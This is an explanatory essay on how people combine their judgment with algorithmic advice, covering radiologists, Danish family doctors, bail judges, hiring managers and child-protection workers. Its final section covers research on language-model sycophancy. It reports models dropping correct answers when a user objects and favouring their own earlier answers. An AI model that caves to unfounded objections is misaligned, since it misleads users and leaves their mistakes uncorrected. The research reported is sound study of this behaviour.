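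| How the radiologist uses the prediction | New odds | Probability of disease |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly | 1.5 | 60% |
| Counts the shadow twice | 4 | 80% |
| Counts the shadow twice, but gives the AI half weight | √4 = 2 | 67% |
| Counts only what is new, but gives it half weight | √1.5 = 1.22 | 55% |

Giving the AI half weight reduces the error from double counting but doesn't remove it. The radiologist in the third row arrives at 67%, still above the correct 60%, even though they give the AI too little weight.

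### Why double counting can do harm when neglect alone can't

The radiologist in the last row only underweights the AI, moving from 50% toward the correct 60% but stopping at 55%. If they order a follow-up test whenever the probability is above some threshold, an underweighted prediction can change their decision only if the full prediction would have changed it too. They can miss some of the benefit but can't do worse on average than they would without the AI, as long as they give their own evidence its full weight.

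Double counting removes this protection because the radiologist can overshoot. With a threshold of 65%, they shouldn't order the test at 50% or 60%, but they do order it at 80% or 67%. At either of those higher estimates, an informative prediction has led to a worse decision than they would have made alone.

Treating the AI's prediction as separate evidence can even push radiologists in the wrong direction. Suppose that 10% of patients have a certain disease and the AI gives this patient a probability of 30%. On its own, that is evidence for the disease, with a likelihood ratio of about 3.9. But the radiologist has already seen a worrying shadow and put the probability at 50%. If the AI usually gives well over 30% to patients who have both such a shadow and the disease, then 30% is mild evidence against the disease. With a likelihood ratio of, say, 0.7, the radiologist should lower their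 estimate to 41%, but treating the prediction as separate evidence would raise it to 79%.

Something like this seems to have happened in the experiment. When the AI gave a probability between 20% and 60%, the radiologists on average raised their own probabilities, although by Bayes' rule they should have lowered them.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how much the value of a second opinion depends on whether it rests on separate evidence. A disease affects one person in a thousand. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and each raise a false alarm for 1% of healthy people. If one of them flags a patient, the probability of disease is 6.5%. If both do and their evidence is independent, it is 83.1%. But if the AI merely repeats what the doctor saw, the probability is still 6.5%, and a doctor who missed the overlap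 would greatly overestimate it.

Amin and colleagues also worked out when double counting outweighs the benefit of an AI's new information. Their model assumes that the doctor gives the AI full weight and treats all its evidence as new. Seeing the AI's prediction always helps on average if the doctor already has less than half of its evidence, but a weak AI makes the doctor's judgment worse if they already have more than half.

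For instance, suppose the doctor already has two thirds of the AI's evidence, and the doctor's evidence is as informative as what was known about such patients beforehand. By their formulas, the AI does harm if it is less than about two thirds as informative as the doctor. The doctor and the AI together do best when the AI is between about two thirds and 1.1 times as informative as the doctor. Above that, the AI does better alone. When the overlap is above three quarters, the doctor and the AI together are never the best choice.

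A radiologist and an AI reading the same X-ray probably notice many of the same things, which would help explain why radiologists gain so little from the AI. Amin and colleagues suggest training AI systems to predict what doctors miss instead of what they already see. They also conclude that an AI that keeps improving will eventually do better alone than with a doctor, unless people learn to use it better.

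### What the radiologists appear to have done

Agarwal and colleagues estimated the weights from the radiologists who assessed the same patients with and without the AI. In the best-fitting version of the model, the radiologists counted shared evidence twice and gave their own evidence a weight of 0.88 and the AI's prediction a weight of 0.26.

These two mistakes can offset each other. In the example with the faint shadow, a weight of 0.26 on the AI's prediction gives a probability of 59%, close to the correct 60%. But in the example where the AI gives 30%, the same weight gives 59% when the correct probability is 41%. No weight above zero can correct an update in the wrong direction. Telling radiologists to trust the AI more could therefore backfire, because it would increase the harm from double counting as well as the benefit from good predictions.

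The researchers used the model to sort the radiologists' readings by whether double counting should make the AI helpful or harmful. They then measured how far the radiologists' probabilities were from the specialists' verdicts, with and without the AI. Negative numbers in the table are improvements.

| What double counting implies | Share of readings | Actual change | Change under Bayes' rule |
|---|---|---|---|
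| AI should help | 25.1% | −9.5 points | −20.8 points |
| AI could help or harm | 52.4% | +3.2 points | −1.0 points |
| AI should harm | 22.5% | +4.2 points | −8.5 points |

Weighted by each row's share of the readings, the actual changes add up to about +0.2 points, so the gains in a quarter of the readings nearly cancel the losses in the rest. Someone who combined the evidence correctly would have improved in all three rows.

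The best-fitting model gets the directions right but predicts much smaller changes than occurred, such as an improvement of only 1.8 points in the top row. It also uses the probabilities each radiologist gave without the AI to estimate what they had noticed, and the researchers hadn't registered this part of the analysis in advance. A version without double counting puts the AI's weight at 0.53, but it fits worse and can't explain why uncertain predictions did harm. The case that radiologists underweight the AI is therefore fairly strong, but the estimate of how much they do so depends on the model.

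### Giving each case to the doctor or the AI

If doctors can't combine the AI's evidence with their own, one remedy is to let either the AI or the doctor decide alone. Agarwal and colleagues calculated what would happen if software used the AI's prediction to send each case to the AI alone, a doctor alone, or a doctor who could see the prediction. They valued a radiologist's time at $10 per patient and tried a wide range of costs for a missed diagnosis.

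For airspace opacity, the best policy gives nearly all cases to the AI when a miss costs less than $100. As the cost rises, more cases go to radiologists, up to 51% of the total, and most of those radiologists would work without the AI. When the AI puts the probability of a finding near zero, it does better alone than a radiologist who sees its prediction. When its prediction is uncertain, radiologists do better than the AI, and seeing the prediction makes them worse. Radiologists also took about 4% longer with the predictions.

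The policy with the fewest costly errors would also save about $4.90 per patient compared with having an unassisted radiologist read every case. That is roughly the saving expected from removing the radiologist from half of the cases.

If radiologists followed Bayes' rule, most cases should instead go to a radiologist with the AI's prediction when a missed diagnosis would do serious harm. The argument for separating doctors from the AI depends on the mistakes doctors make now, and would weaken if training could correct those mistakes.

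The researchers calculated this remedy directly from how accurate the radiologists and the AI were, so it doesn't depend on the model of the two weights, but they didn't test it in the experiment. They also calculated it for one finding at a time, and a radiologist who has to check an X-ray for a possible tumor can't save much time by leaving the lungs to the AI. Radiologists who know they get only the difficult cases may also read them differently.

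The software also needs an AI whose confidence is some indication of its accuracy. CheXpert's confidence was, at least when it gave very low probabilities. Confidence was much less useful when Xu and colleagues tried to divide questions between people and GPT-5-mini.

Pranav Rajpurkar, one of the researchers behind the radiology experiment, and the cardiologist Eric Topol have since argued for separating the roles of doctors and AI more generally. *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, describes three arrangements they propose. In one, doctors and AI divide up the cases. In another, the AI prepares the patient's background from the medical records and the radiologist then interprets the scan. In the third, the radiologist makes the diagnosis and the AI drafts the report. Rajpurkar and Topol call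 for pilot programs in clinics.

### The same result from a dipstick and an AI

Radiologists might give an AI's predictions too little weight because they misjudge its accuracy, because it is an AI, or because they have trouble combining any two opinions. In *AI adoption by human experts*, Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026) isolated the effect of the AI label by giving doctors equally accurate results from a familiar test and from an AI.

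The 372 participants were family doctors from about a fifth of Denmark's family medicine clinics. Each doctor read six short descriptions of invented patients who might have a urinary tract infection and estimated the probability of infection. The doctors then saw a positive or negative test result and estimated the probability again. For half of the doctors, the result came from a dipstick, a strip that changes color in urine and that they use routinely. For the others, it came from a hypothetical AI tool that predicted the laboratory result from the patient's medical records and dipstick test. The researchers told both groups how accurate their test was, giving the same accuracy for each, and asked the AI group to assume that the tool had clinical approval.

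Doctors changed their estimates by an average of 18.5 percentage points after a dipstick result, and by 7.6 points (41%) less after an AI result.

Much of this gap came from doctors who barely used the AI. About 34% of the AI group changed their estimate by less than three points in at least four of the six cases, compared with 7% of the dipstick group. The doctors in the AI group who did this tended to work in clinics that made less use of technology such as video and email consultations. Huang and colleagues found no sign that these doctors were worse at prescribing antibiotics, older, or less familiar with chatbots.

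An AI label can also make people rely on a judgment more. The Greek teachers in the grading experiment corrected a harsh mark less when they thought it came from an AI. One difference is that the teachers compared the AI with a colleague they knew nothing about, while the Danish doctors compared it with a test they had used for years.

### A negative result should count for more

Both tests had a sensitivity of 80%, meaning that they were positive for 80% of infected patients. They had a specificity of 60%, meaning that they were negative for 60% of uninfected ones. The likelihood ratios follow from these two numbers:

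positive result: 80% / 40% = 2

negative result: 20% / 60% = 1/3

A positive result doubles the odds of infection, while a negative result cuts them to a third. If a doctor's initial estimate is 50%, a positive result should raise it to 67% and a negative one should lower it to 25%. The negative result should therefore have a larger effect.

Huang and colleagues used the same kind of model as the radiology experiment to estimate how much weight the doctors gave each result. The table shows what those weights would mean for a doctor who starts at 50%.

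| | Weight on positive result | Weight on negative result | Probability after positive | Probability after negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule | 1 | 1 | 67% | 25% |
| Dipstick | 1.07 | 1.12 | 68% | 23% |
| AI tool | 0.87 | 0.55 | 65% | 35% |

Doctors used the dipstick almost perfectly. But they treated the AI's positive and negative results as equally strong evidence, changing their estimates by about 15 points in either direction, so they underweighted its negative results most.

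This affected what they prescribed. When doctors had planned to give antibiotics, they dropped the plan in about 40% of cases after a negative dipstick result, but in only about 25% after a negative AI result. Overall, they prescribed antibiotics after 14% of negative dipstick results and about 18% of negative AI results, though this smaller difference could be due to chance. After a positive result, the AI label made no significant difference.

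The patients were invented, so we can't know how many of these prescriptions would have been unnecessary. But if the stated accuracy is right, doctors who give too little weight to a negative result will prescribe antibiotics to more people who don't need them, which contributes to antibiotic resistance.

Huang and colleagues think the doctors handled the dipstick well because they had learned a rule for it. Medical students memorize that a negative result on a highly sensitive test helps rule a disease out, and Danish doctors routinely apply this to dipsticks. They had no such habit for the AI, and knowing its sensitivity and specificity wasn't enough for them to handle its predictions equally well.

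### Counting the dipstick twice

The Danish experiment also tested double counting more directly than the radiology experiment could, because the researchers told the doctors exactly how much of the AI's prediction came from something they had already noticed. Radiologists can't tell exactly how much this is.

In three more cases, every doctor saw both a dipstick result and an AI result, which always agreed. The researchers told some doctors that the AI had already used the dipstick result, and repeated this on every screen. They told the others that it hadn't. For the first group, the dipstick added little or nothing to the AI's prediction, so these doctors should have changed their estimates less, by about 7 points on average. But both groups changed them by about 21 points.

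The extra dipstick result also changed prescriptions. Earlier in the survey, some doctors saw a positive AI result for a patient with mild symptoms, and they prescribed antibiotics in about 8% of these cases. The rate roughly doubled when they saw the same AI result for a similar patient alongside a positive dipstick, which was already factored into the AI result. This comparison covers only 130 decisions by 80 doctors, so the size of the increase is uncertain.

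A doctor who puts the probability of infection at 20% should raise it to 33% after the positive AI result. The dipstick in these cases had a likelihood ratio of 1.4, so if the doctor counts the dipstick result again, the estimate goes up to 41%.

The double counting is hard to defend on the grounds that doctors read a dipstick better than an AI does, since fewer than 30% of them thought they did, and the others double counted just as much. More than three quarters still said it was important to see the dipstick separately. But if AI systems show the evidence behind their predictions, doctors may take it as further confirmation. Hiding the evidence would avoid this, but it would also make the AI's mistakes harder to catch.

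### When it makes sense to discount an AI

The Danish doctors had never used the AI tool, and a number in a survey isn't the same as years of experience. Some wrote that they didn't trust it or couldn't see how it worked. Huang and colleagues argue that ordinary caution can't explain the results, because the doctors who did take the AI's results into account responded to positive ones as strongly as to a positive dipstick. However, the researchers identified these doctors by how much they changed their estimates, so their strong response isn't surprising.

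Caution could also produce the equal response to positive and negative results. Suppose a doctor thinks there is a one-in-four chance that the tool is useless and gives a positive result to 20% of patients whether or not they are infected. The doctor should then expect a positive result for 65% of infected patients (three quarters of 80% plus a quarter of 20%) and 35% of uninfected patients. A doctor who starts at 50% should therefore move to 65% after a positive result and 35% after a negative one, which are exactly the AI figures in the table. I chose these numbers to fit the table, so they don't show that doctors reasoned this way.

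They do show that the pattern is compatible with a sensible doubt about an unproven tool.

In one hospital system, such doubts apparently faded with experience. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed 389 radiologists who used an AI to check 117,063 scans for blood clots in the lungs. In the first year, the radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the AI flagged, and by the second year they rejected 12%.

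The radiologists may have learned that the flags were usually right, or they may have stopped checking them carefully. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues can't tell which, because they know when the radiologists and the AI disagreed but not who was right. Radiologists who rarely opened the AI's alerts and those who opened them most often both agreed with 81% of its flags, while those in between agreed with 91%. Some rejections therefore probably came from radiologists who hadn't looked at the AI's evidence, and others from radiologists who had studied it closely.

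Private information is another good reason to depart from an AI's prediction, though the doctor should still give the prediction full weight. Suppose a doctor knows something about a patient that puts the odds of disease at 1 to 9, and the AI predicts disease with a likelihood ratio of 4, given what the doctor knows. Giving the prediction full weight raises the probability of disease from 10% to 31%, so the doctor can still reasonably conclude that the patient is probably healthy. An override therefore doesn't prove that the doctor gave the AI's prediction too little weight. The same applies to bail judges, who may know things about a defendant that a risk score leaves out.

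Private information can't explain the 41% gap in Denmark, because both groups read the same descriptions of the same invented patients. In principle, it also can't explain why the radiologists gave the AI little weight, because the model already includes what they knew from their own reading.

Liability could affect doctors' decisions in two ways. A doctor who fears a lawsuit over a missed disease has a reason to order a test at a lower probability of disease, but no reason to change their estimate of that probability. Doctors who expect more blame for following a wrong AI prediction than for ignoring a correct one also have a reason to discount the AI, but doing so protects them rather than the patient.

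None of the Danish doctors mentioned liability when the researchers asked what had influenced their use of the AI. That may be because Denmark's compensation system for injured patients doesn't assign blame to individuals, so their answers may not hold for doctors elsewhere. In the study by Agarwal and colleagues, radiologists lowered their probabilities when the AI was confident that a finding was absent, and the AI helped them most in those cases. This doesn't fit an explanation the researchers considered, that fear of liability made the radiologists unwilling to rule a finding out, so that they raised their probabilities when the AI's was higher but never lowered them.

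## Judges who override a risk score

Bail judges, like doctors, may have information that the risk score leaves out and that justifies an override. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) used nearly three and a half years of decisions from a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States to test how well judges use their discretion to overrule a risk score.

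After an arrest, a bail judge decides whether the defendant goes home or stays in jail until the case ends. Under the law in this city, judges should release most defendants while keeping pretrial misconduct low. Pretrial misconduct means missing a court date or being arrested again before the case ends. Judges may consider a defendant's circumstances only if they are relevant to the risk of misconduct.

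The algorithm adds up points for things like age, past convictions and pending charges, and produces two scores from 1 to 6, one for each kind of misconduct. It recommends jail for anyone with the highest score for risk of a new arrest, and release for everyone else, sometimes with regular check-ins. Judges see the scores in a report that also includes details the algorithm doesn't use, such as the defendant's address and a description of the charges. They usually decide from the report, before a video hearing that lasts less than five minutes.

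The data cover 62 judges and 37,855 cases.

| | Released | Detained | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm recommended release | 28,208 | 3,784 | 12% |
| Algorithm recommended detention | 3,142 | 2,721 | 54% |

Judges made more harsh overrides than lenient ones. They rejected more than half of the recommendations to detain, but the algorithm recommended release far more often than detention. In nearly a third of the harsh overrides, the court's pretrial services officer had also recommended departing from the algorithm.

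### Nobody sees what detained defendants would have done

Of the defendants released against the algorithm's advice, 29% missed court or were arrested again, compared with 14% of those released in line with it. This doesn't show that the lenient overrides were mistakes, because these defendants were riskier to begin with and the judges may have picked the safest of them. We can't tell whether they did, because we don't know what the others, who stayed in jail, would have done if released.

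Outcomes after release are unknown for defendants whom judges detained, which researchers call the selective labels problem. Guessing those outcomes doesn't solve it, because the result depends too heavily on the guess. The share of judges who did worse than the algorithm ranges from about 98%, if every detained defendant would have behaved perfectly, to zero, if every detained defendant would have missed court or been rearrested.

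Defendants' outcomes also depend on a judge's leniency. A judge who releases more people will usually have to release riskier ones, so their defendants may get into more trouble even if the judge is excellent at predicting who will.

Angelova and colleagues account for leniency by comparing each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. A judge who releases 80% of defendants is compared with the algorithm releasing the 80% with the lowest risk scores. A judge who overrode the algorithm only to release more or fewer people would have chosen the same defendants and had the same misconduct rate, so any difference in that rate comes from disagreement about who is risky.

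That still requires knowing how the 80% with the lowest scores would have behaved if all of them had gone free. The researchers used the court's schedule to estimate this. Judges worked rotating shifts around the clock, so people arrested at the same time and place were assigned to judges almost at random, and each judge saw a similar mix of defendants. Some judges released nearly everyone below a given score, so the misconduct rate among those defendants should be close to the rate for the whole group. For each of nine score cutoffs, the researchers plotted each judge's misconduct rate against their release rate, drew a straight line through the points, and extended it to a release rate of 100%.

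By this method, the misconduct rate would have been 13.0% among the 80% of defendants with the lowest risk scores, 14.5% among the lowest 95%, and 14.7% among all defendants. The next table applies these rates to two hypothetical judges who each see 1,000 defendants.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants released | 800 | 950 |
| Misconduct among them | 128 (16.0%) | 133 (14.0%) |
| Misconduct if the algorithm chose the same number | 104 (13.0%) | 138 (14.5%) |
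| Misconduct if chance chose the same number | 118 (14.7%) | 140 (14.7%) |

More of Judge B's defendants committed misconduct, but only because B released more people. B chose slightly better than the algorithm would have. Judge A's choices led to 24 more cases of misconduct than the algorithm's would have, and A would have done better by choosing 800 defendants at random.

### Most judges did worse than the algorithm

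On average, the real judges were more like Judge A. At the same release rates, the misconduct rate among defendants they released was 2.4 percentage points higher than under the algorithm, an increase of about 15%. Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, 10% did better, and 69% did worse than chance. They repeat the 90% and 10% figures in the abstract of the version published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025.

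The 90% is an estimate that corrects for luck. In the raw results, 76% of judges did worse than the algorithm. The correction assumes that the judges' true performance follows a bell curve, though another method gives 92%. The 90% estimate implies that about six of the 62 judges did at least as well as the algorithm, but the data are too noisy to identify them reliably. Still, the differences between judges aren't all luck, since those who did badly in the first half of their cases tended to do badly in the second half too.

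The comparison with chance is much less secure than the comparison with the algorithm.

| | Judges worse than the algorithm | Judges worse than chance |
|---|---|---|
| Main analysis | 90% | 69% |
| Curved instead of straight line | 98% | 92% |
| No adjustment for shift | 97% | 41% |
| Missed court dates only | 76% | 20% |
| New arrests only | 89% | 84% |
| Felony cases only | 78% | 14% |

A rough calculation shows why the right-hand column changes so much. The misconduct rate was 15.9% among people the judges released, but the estimated rate for all defendants is only 14.7%. If both figures are right, the people in jail would have had a rate of only about 9%, even though 42% of them had the algorithm's highest score for a new arrest. That would mean the judges jailed people who were safer, on average, than those they released. This is possible, but if the true rate for all defendants were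 one point higher, which is well within the margin of error, the rate for people in jail would be about 15%, close to the rate for those released. Raising the algorithm's rates by a point as well would still leave the judges 1.4 points behind it, so the comparison between the judges and the algorithm is more reliable.

Angelova and colleagues point out that the city could release everyone and have a lower misconduct rate than it has now. That would free about 1,950 more people a year, so the number of incidents would still rise, by roughly 170 a year on the same figures.

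### What the better judges did differently

To see what set the better judges apart, the researchers divided the 62 into 19 who might plausibly have beaten the algorithm and 43 who almost certainly hadn't. The bar for the first group was low, and many of the 19 probably did worse than the algorithm too. As a group, though, the 19 had a misconduct rate 1.5 points below the algorithm's, while the rate for the 43 was 3.5 points above it. These figures exaggerate the gap, because the researchers sorted the judges by the same results they then compared.

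The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others. The two groups also didn't differ detectably in experience, gender, race or political party. Former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group.

Both groups also used the algorithm's inputs in much the same way. The researchers built models that predicted each group's decisions from those inputs, and following either model would have produced nearly the same misconduct rate. The better judges did better than the model of their decisions, while the weaker judges did worse than theirs. Angelova and colleagues conclude that the groups differ in how they use private information that the algorithm lacks.

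Some of this information is in the reports. An out-of-state address only weakly predicts misconduct, but it lowered a defendant's chance of release by 9 points among weaker judges and by 3 points among better judges. The weaker judges reacted less than the better ones to a charge of violence against an adult, which does predict misconduct.

Weaker judges also seem to have been more easily shaken by recent cases. When a judge heard the case of someone arrested for a homicide or another serious violent felony while on pretrial release, the release rate over the next four shifts fell by 5.6 percentage points among weaker judges and hardly changed among better ones. This difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Usually a different judge had released that person, and the case had nothing to do with the defendants who came next. The National Bureau of Economic Research summary *Algorithms,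 Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024) shows the weaker judges' release rate about 12 points below normal at its lowest. Across all judges, almost the entire drop fell on non-white defendants.

The researchers also asked judges what they considered when deciding whether to set money bail, and 28 answered. Better judges reported giving less weight to race and more to mental health, drug use and whether the defendant could afford to pay. This fits their decisions in court, where they set money bail less often and required supervision or drug treatment more often.

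These findings are plausible, but they leave most of the gap unexplained. About 1 point of the weaker judges' 3.5-point shortfall comes from habits that the researchers could predict from the algorithm's inputs and the other details in the reports. That share is oddly small if judges mostly decide from the reports. The rest could come from misused private information or from inconsistency, with the same judge treating similar defendants differently from one day to the next.

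Supervision and treatment might also prevent misconduct. If so, some of the better judges may have used them to prevent more of it, without being any better at predicting it. The method can't distinguish prevention from prediction, because it assumes that a released defendant poses the same risk whichever judge they get.

### Were the judges trying to do something else?

A judge who cares mainly about violence might accept more missed court dates in return for fewer assaults, and counting both equally would underrate that judge. Angelova and colleagues checked this by counting only violent arrests, and 94% of judges still did worse than the algorithm. When they weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, 91% did worse. Judges might also be giving up some accuracy to treat racial groups more equally. Among defendants with the same risk of misconduct, about a third of judges had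 smaller racial gaps in release than the algorithm. But these tended to be the more accurate judges, so fairness doesn't explain why the others did badly.

Neither check covers every other aim a judge could have. A judge might accept a somewhat higher risk and release a single parent because jail would be especially hard on the children. The law in this city doesn't allow that, so the judge would still be failing to do the job as the law defines it. But the judge wouldn't be mistaken about the risk, and someone who thinks the law is too narrow might prefer the judge's choice.

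A more serious objection concerns how misconduct was measured. Three quarters of the defendants counted for misconduct were counted only because of a new arrest, and arrests depend on where police patrol as well as on who commits crimes. The city built its algorithm to predict recorded arrests, so if the records are skewed, the algorithm gets credit for predicting the skew. A judge who correctly saw that someone was likely to be arrested but not dangerous would get no credit. Missed court dates depend much less on policing, and 76% of judges did worse than the algorithm on those. The main finding therefore holds in a weaker form, though the study doesn't show how much of the rest is due to policing.

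The release records are imperfect too. "Released" means the defendant got out before trial, including by paying bail, and 82% of the lenient overrides involved money bail. In some of those cases, the judge may have set an amount expected to keep the defendant in jail. But the better judges also had lower misconduct rates among defendants released without money bail, so this can't fully explain the difference between the groups.

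The algorithm's simplicity makes the judges' results more embarrassing. When the researchers substituted a machine-learning model trained on the same information, the share of judges who did worse than the model rose to 95%. Pretrial risk scores in general aren't very accurate. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) cites a review of six of them, in which, between 64% and 73% of the time, a person who went on to commit misconduct had a higher score than one who didn't.

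Most judges in the study did worse than the algorithm would have done alone. All of them could see its recommendation, so the results don't show whether seeing it helped them.

### A county where the algorithm did worse

The best evidence on the other side is a randomized trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyzed 1,891 hearings in which the judge chose between requiring cash bail and releasing the defendant on a signature. Chance determined whether the judge saw a recommendation from the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used risk score. Seeing the recommendation didn't make the judge's decisions more accurate. Following it every time would have made them less accurate, whether the outcome was a missed court date or new violent crime.

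The Wisconsin and mid-Atlantic studies conflict partly because the two teams count errors differently. Ben-Michael and colleagues count an error whenever a defendant who would have behaved well has to pay cash bail. In the cases where the judge didn't see the algorithm's output, the algorithm would have required cash bail 36% of the time, and the judge required it 25% of the time. Since most defendants behave well, a harsher rule makes more of these errors even if it ranks defendants by risk better than the judge does. Angelova and colleagues remove this effect by holding the release rate equal. Their comparison is the better test of whether the judge or the algorithm can tell risky defendants from safe ones, but a county deciding whether to adopt an algorithm's recommendations as they stand needs a comparison like the Wisconsin one.

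The Wisconsin trial is also weak evidence about judges in general. Grimon and Mills (2025) point out in *Better Together?* that it evaluated only one judge, who may have been a good one.

### Hiring managers and child-protection workers

Overrides went badly in hiring too. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 firms that gave applicants for low-skilled service jobs an online test and rated them green, yellow or red. Managers could hire whom they liked. Half of the workers who left did so within 99 days, after weeks of paid training, so firms wanted people who would stay. Managers who more often hired a lower-rated applicant over an available higher-rated one got workers who left sooner. In the firms that recorded output, these workers didn't make up for it by being more productive.

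The hiring data don't include job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant after every green one had turned the job down would appear to have overruled the test. Hoffman and colleagues tried to limit this problem but couldn't remove it. Their finding also differs from the bail finding, where more frequent overrides weren't clearly associated with worse results.

The evidence from child protection is more encouraging. Hotline workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, use a risk score from 1 to 20 to help decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. For a time, a glitch fed the software some wrong information. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that workers were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even when dismissing a report required a supervisor's approval. Many of the errors were small, and the study doesn't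 show whether children were safer as a result. But the workers apparently made use of other information they had, from the call itself and the family's records.

Grimon and Mills measured what happened to children in a randomized trial of a similar score, with 4,681 cases in another county. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to choose which families to investigate, and they could look up the score for a random set of families. Children's hospital admissions for injuries fell by 21% when the teams could see the score, with no increase in the overall rate of investigations. The teams didn't just investigate the families with the highest scores. Grimon and Mills estimate that workers with the score did better than the score alone would have, and better than they would have if required to investigate every high-scoring family. They calculated these comparisons rather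 than testing them, because the county couldn't legally let software decide.

One likely reason discretion helped here and hurt in the bail court is that the child-protection score predicts whether a child will end up in foster care within two years, while the workers have to decide whether a visit would do any good. A family with a long history may gain little from another investigation. A bail judge's legal task is to predict almost exactly what the algorithm predicts, so the judge has less to add. The social workers also knew what the caller had just reported, while the score was based on past records. Their notes suggest that having the history summed up in a number freed them to discuss what had changed. They also decided as a group, which may have filtered out some individual quirks, though the trial included no randomized comparison of teams and individuals.

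### Who should have the last word

Many rules for high-stakes decisions let software advise but require a person to decide. The bail study suggests that this requirement can make decisions less accurate, and that the size of the effect depends on who decides. Angelova and colleagues conclude that no single policy on human oversight will suit every setting. An obvious response is to allow overrides only by judges who make them well.

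It would be hard to identify the good judges from their results. The average judge in the study had about 610 cases and released about 500 people. With a misconduct rate near 16%, chance would move a judge's result by about 3 percentage points in either direction, more than the typical 2.4-point gap between a judge and the algorithm. Even after more than three years on the job, many ordinary judges would be indistinguishable from the algorithm, and some good ones would look bad.

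Angelova and colleagues suggest teaching judges which facts matter, telling them what the people they released went on to do, and giving the algorithm the information that good judges use. Nobody has tested these remedies on bail judges. Feedback is also incomplete, because a judge can learn that a released defendant committed a crime but never that a jailed one would have stayed out of trouble. Judges who learn only from mistaken releases will probably become harsher.

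Removing the power to override would leave nobody to catch a fault like the one in Allegheny County, and it wouldn't take human judgment out of the process. For *Overriding (In)justice*, Riley (2024) interviewed 74 people who work in or around pretrial services and found that officers shape the scores before a judge sees them, for example by deciding what counts as having a job. Some did this deliberately to change a result they thought was unfair.

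The wording of the advice also affects judges' decisions. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found that recommending leniency raised the rate of lenient bail decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases, apart from any effect of the risk prediction itself. Albright thinks a recommendation may change the consequences of a decision for the judge, perhaps because a judge who followed the advice can share the blame if things go wrong. A court that wants fewer harsh overrides might therefore reduce them somewhat by recommending release more explicitly, without taking any power from judges.

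Courts could also regulate kinds of override instead of kinds of judge. One judge's record is too short to support many conclusions, but the 62 judges together made nearly 7,000 overrides, enough to study whether overrides based on an out-of-state address, or made just after a shocking case, tend to be mistakes. A court could then ask for a second opinion on the kinds that do and leave the rest alone. Allegheny County already required a supervisor's approval for some overrides, and its workers still rejected wrong scores.

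## A language model told that it is wrong

A bail judge who doubts a risk score can only overrule it. Someone who doubts a chatbot's answer can say so, and the chatbot may then change it. An expert who spots a mistake can get a better answer this way. But if the expert is wrong, the chatbot may drop a correct answer and leave the expert's mistake uncorrected.

An objection can therefore have four results.

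| | Model keeps its answer | Model drops its answer |
|---|---|---|
| Answer was right | Justified firmness | Caving |
| Answer was wrong | Stubbornness | Correction, if the new answer is right |

Most research on sycophancy has counted only caving. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, gives a formula that counts corrections too. Suppose a model's first answer is right with probability a. After an objection, it swaps a share k of its right answers for wrong ones and a share c of its wrong answers for right ones. Then:

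change in accuracy = (1 − a)c − ak

Objections raise a model's accuracy only when its initial accuracy, a, is below c / (c + k), where c is the share of its wrong answers that it corrects and k is the share of its right answers that it abandons. Take a model that is right 80% of the time, corrects 30% of its wrong answers and abandons 10% of its right ones, which puts the threshold at 75%. If a user objects to all of its answers to 1,000 questions, the model loses 80 right answers and corrects 60 wrong ones. Making it half as willing to change its answers would save 40 of the right answers but leave 30 more mistakes uncorrected. Making it more willing would correct more mistakes but lose more right answers. A model can improve on both counts only if something helps it tell its right answers from its wrong ones, and a bare "I don't think that's right" gives it little help with that.

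The formula assumes that the user objects to every answer, as researchers usually do. A real expert objects more often when the model is wrong. If the expert objects to 60% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones, the same model loses only 8 right answers and corrects 36 wrong ones. So how easily a model should change its answer depends on who is objecting, which the model usually can't verify.

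### Hiding a model's answer from itself

In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) tested what makes a language model change its answer. They gave Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, 2,000 two-choice questions about the latitude of cities. They aimed for a difficulty at which the model would get about three quarters right.

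A second message then gave Gemma advice that supposedly came from another language model. The researchers had made up both the adviser's answer and its accuracy, which ranged from 50% (no better than a coin toss) to 100%. The advice opposed Gemma's first answer, agreed with it or was blank. Gemma could see its first answer half of the time, and the other half, the researchers replaced it with "xx". They tested Gemma on every question in all 36 combinations of accuracy, type of advice and whether the first answer was visible.

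This experiment would be impossible with people, because they remember their answers. A language model has no access to its earlier answer unless the answer is included in its input, so the researchers could hide the answer while keeping a record of the model's confidence. They calculated that confidence from the probability the model gave each option.

| Advice | Changed its answer, first answer hidden | Changed its answer, first answer shown |
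|---|---|---|
| Opposing | 85.0% | 39.2% |
| None | about 12% | 0% |
| Agreeing | almost 0% | 0% |
| Average | 32.5% | 13.1% |

(The 12% follows from the other figures in its column.)

Showing Gemma its own answer made it much less likely to change that answer and raised its confidence by about 21 percentage points, although the answer contained no new information. Kumaran and colleagues call this a choice-supportive bias. It disappeared when they told Gemma that the answer came from a different model. On an easy task, picking the even number out of two, Gemma changed its visible answer 8.8% of the time, but 74.5% of the time when the researchers had secretly swapped in the wrong number, so it wasn't just copying what it was shown.

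Other models show a similar bias toward their own answers. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that six open models assigned up to 26% more confidence to their own answers than to identical answers from a user.

### How much the advice should have counted

Changing an answer after opposing advice isn't necessarily a mistake, so Kumaran and colleagues compared Gemma with an ideal observer who follows Bayes' rule. If the adviser is right with probability q and disagrees, the ideal observer updates like this:

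new odds on the first answer = old odds × (1 − q) / q

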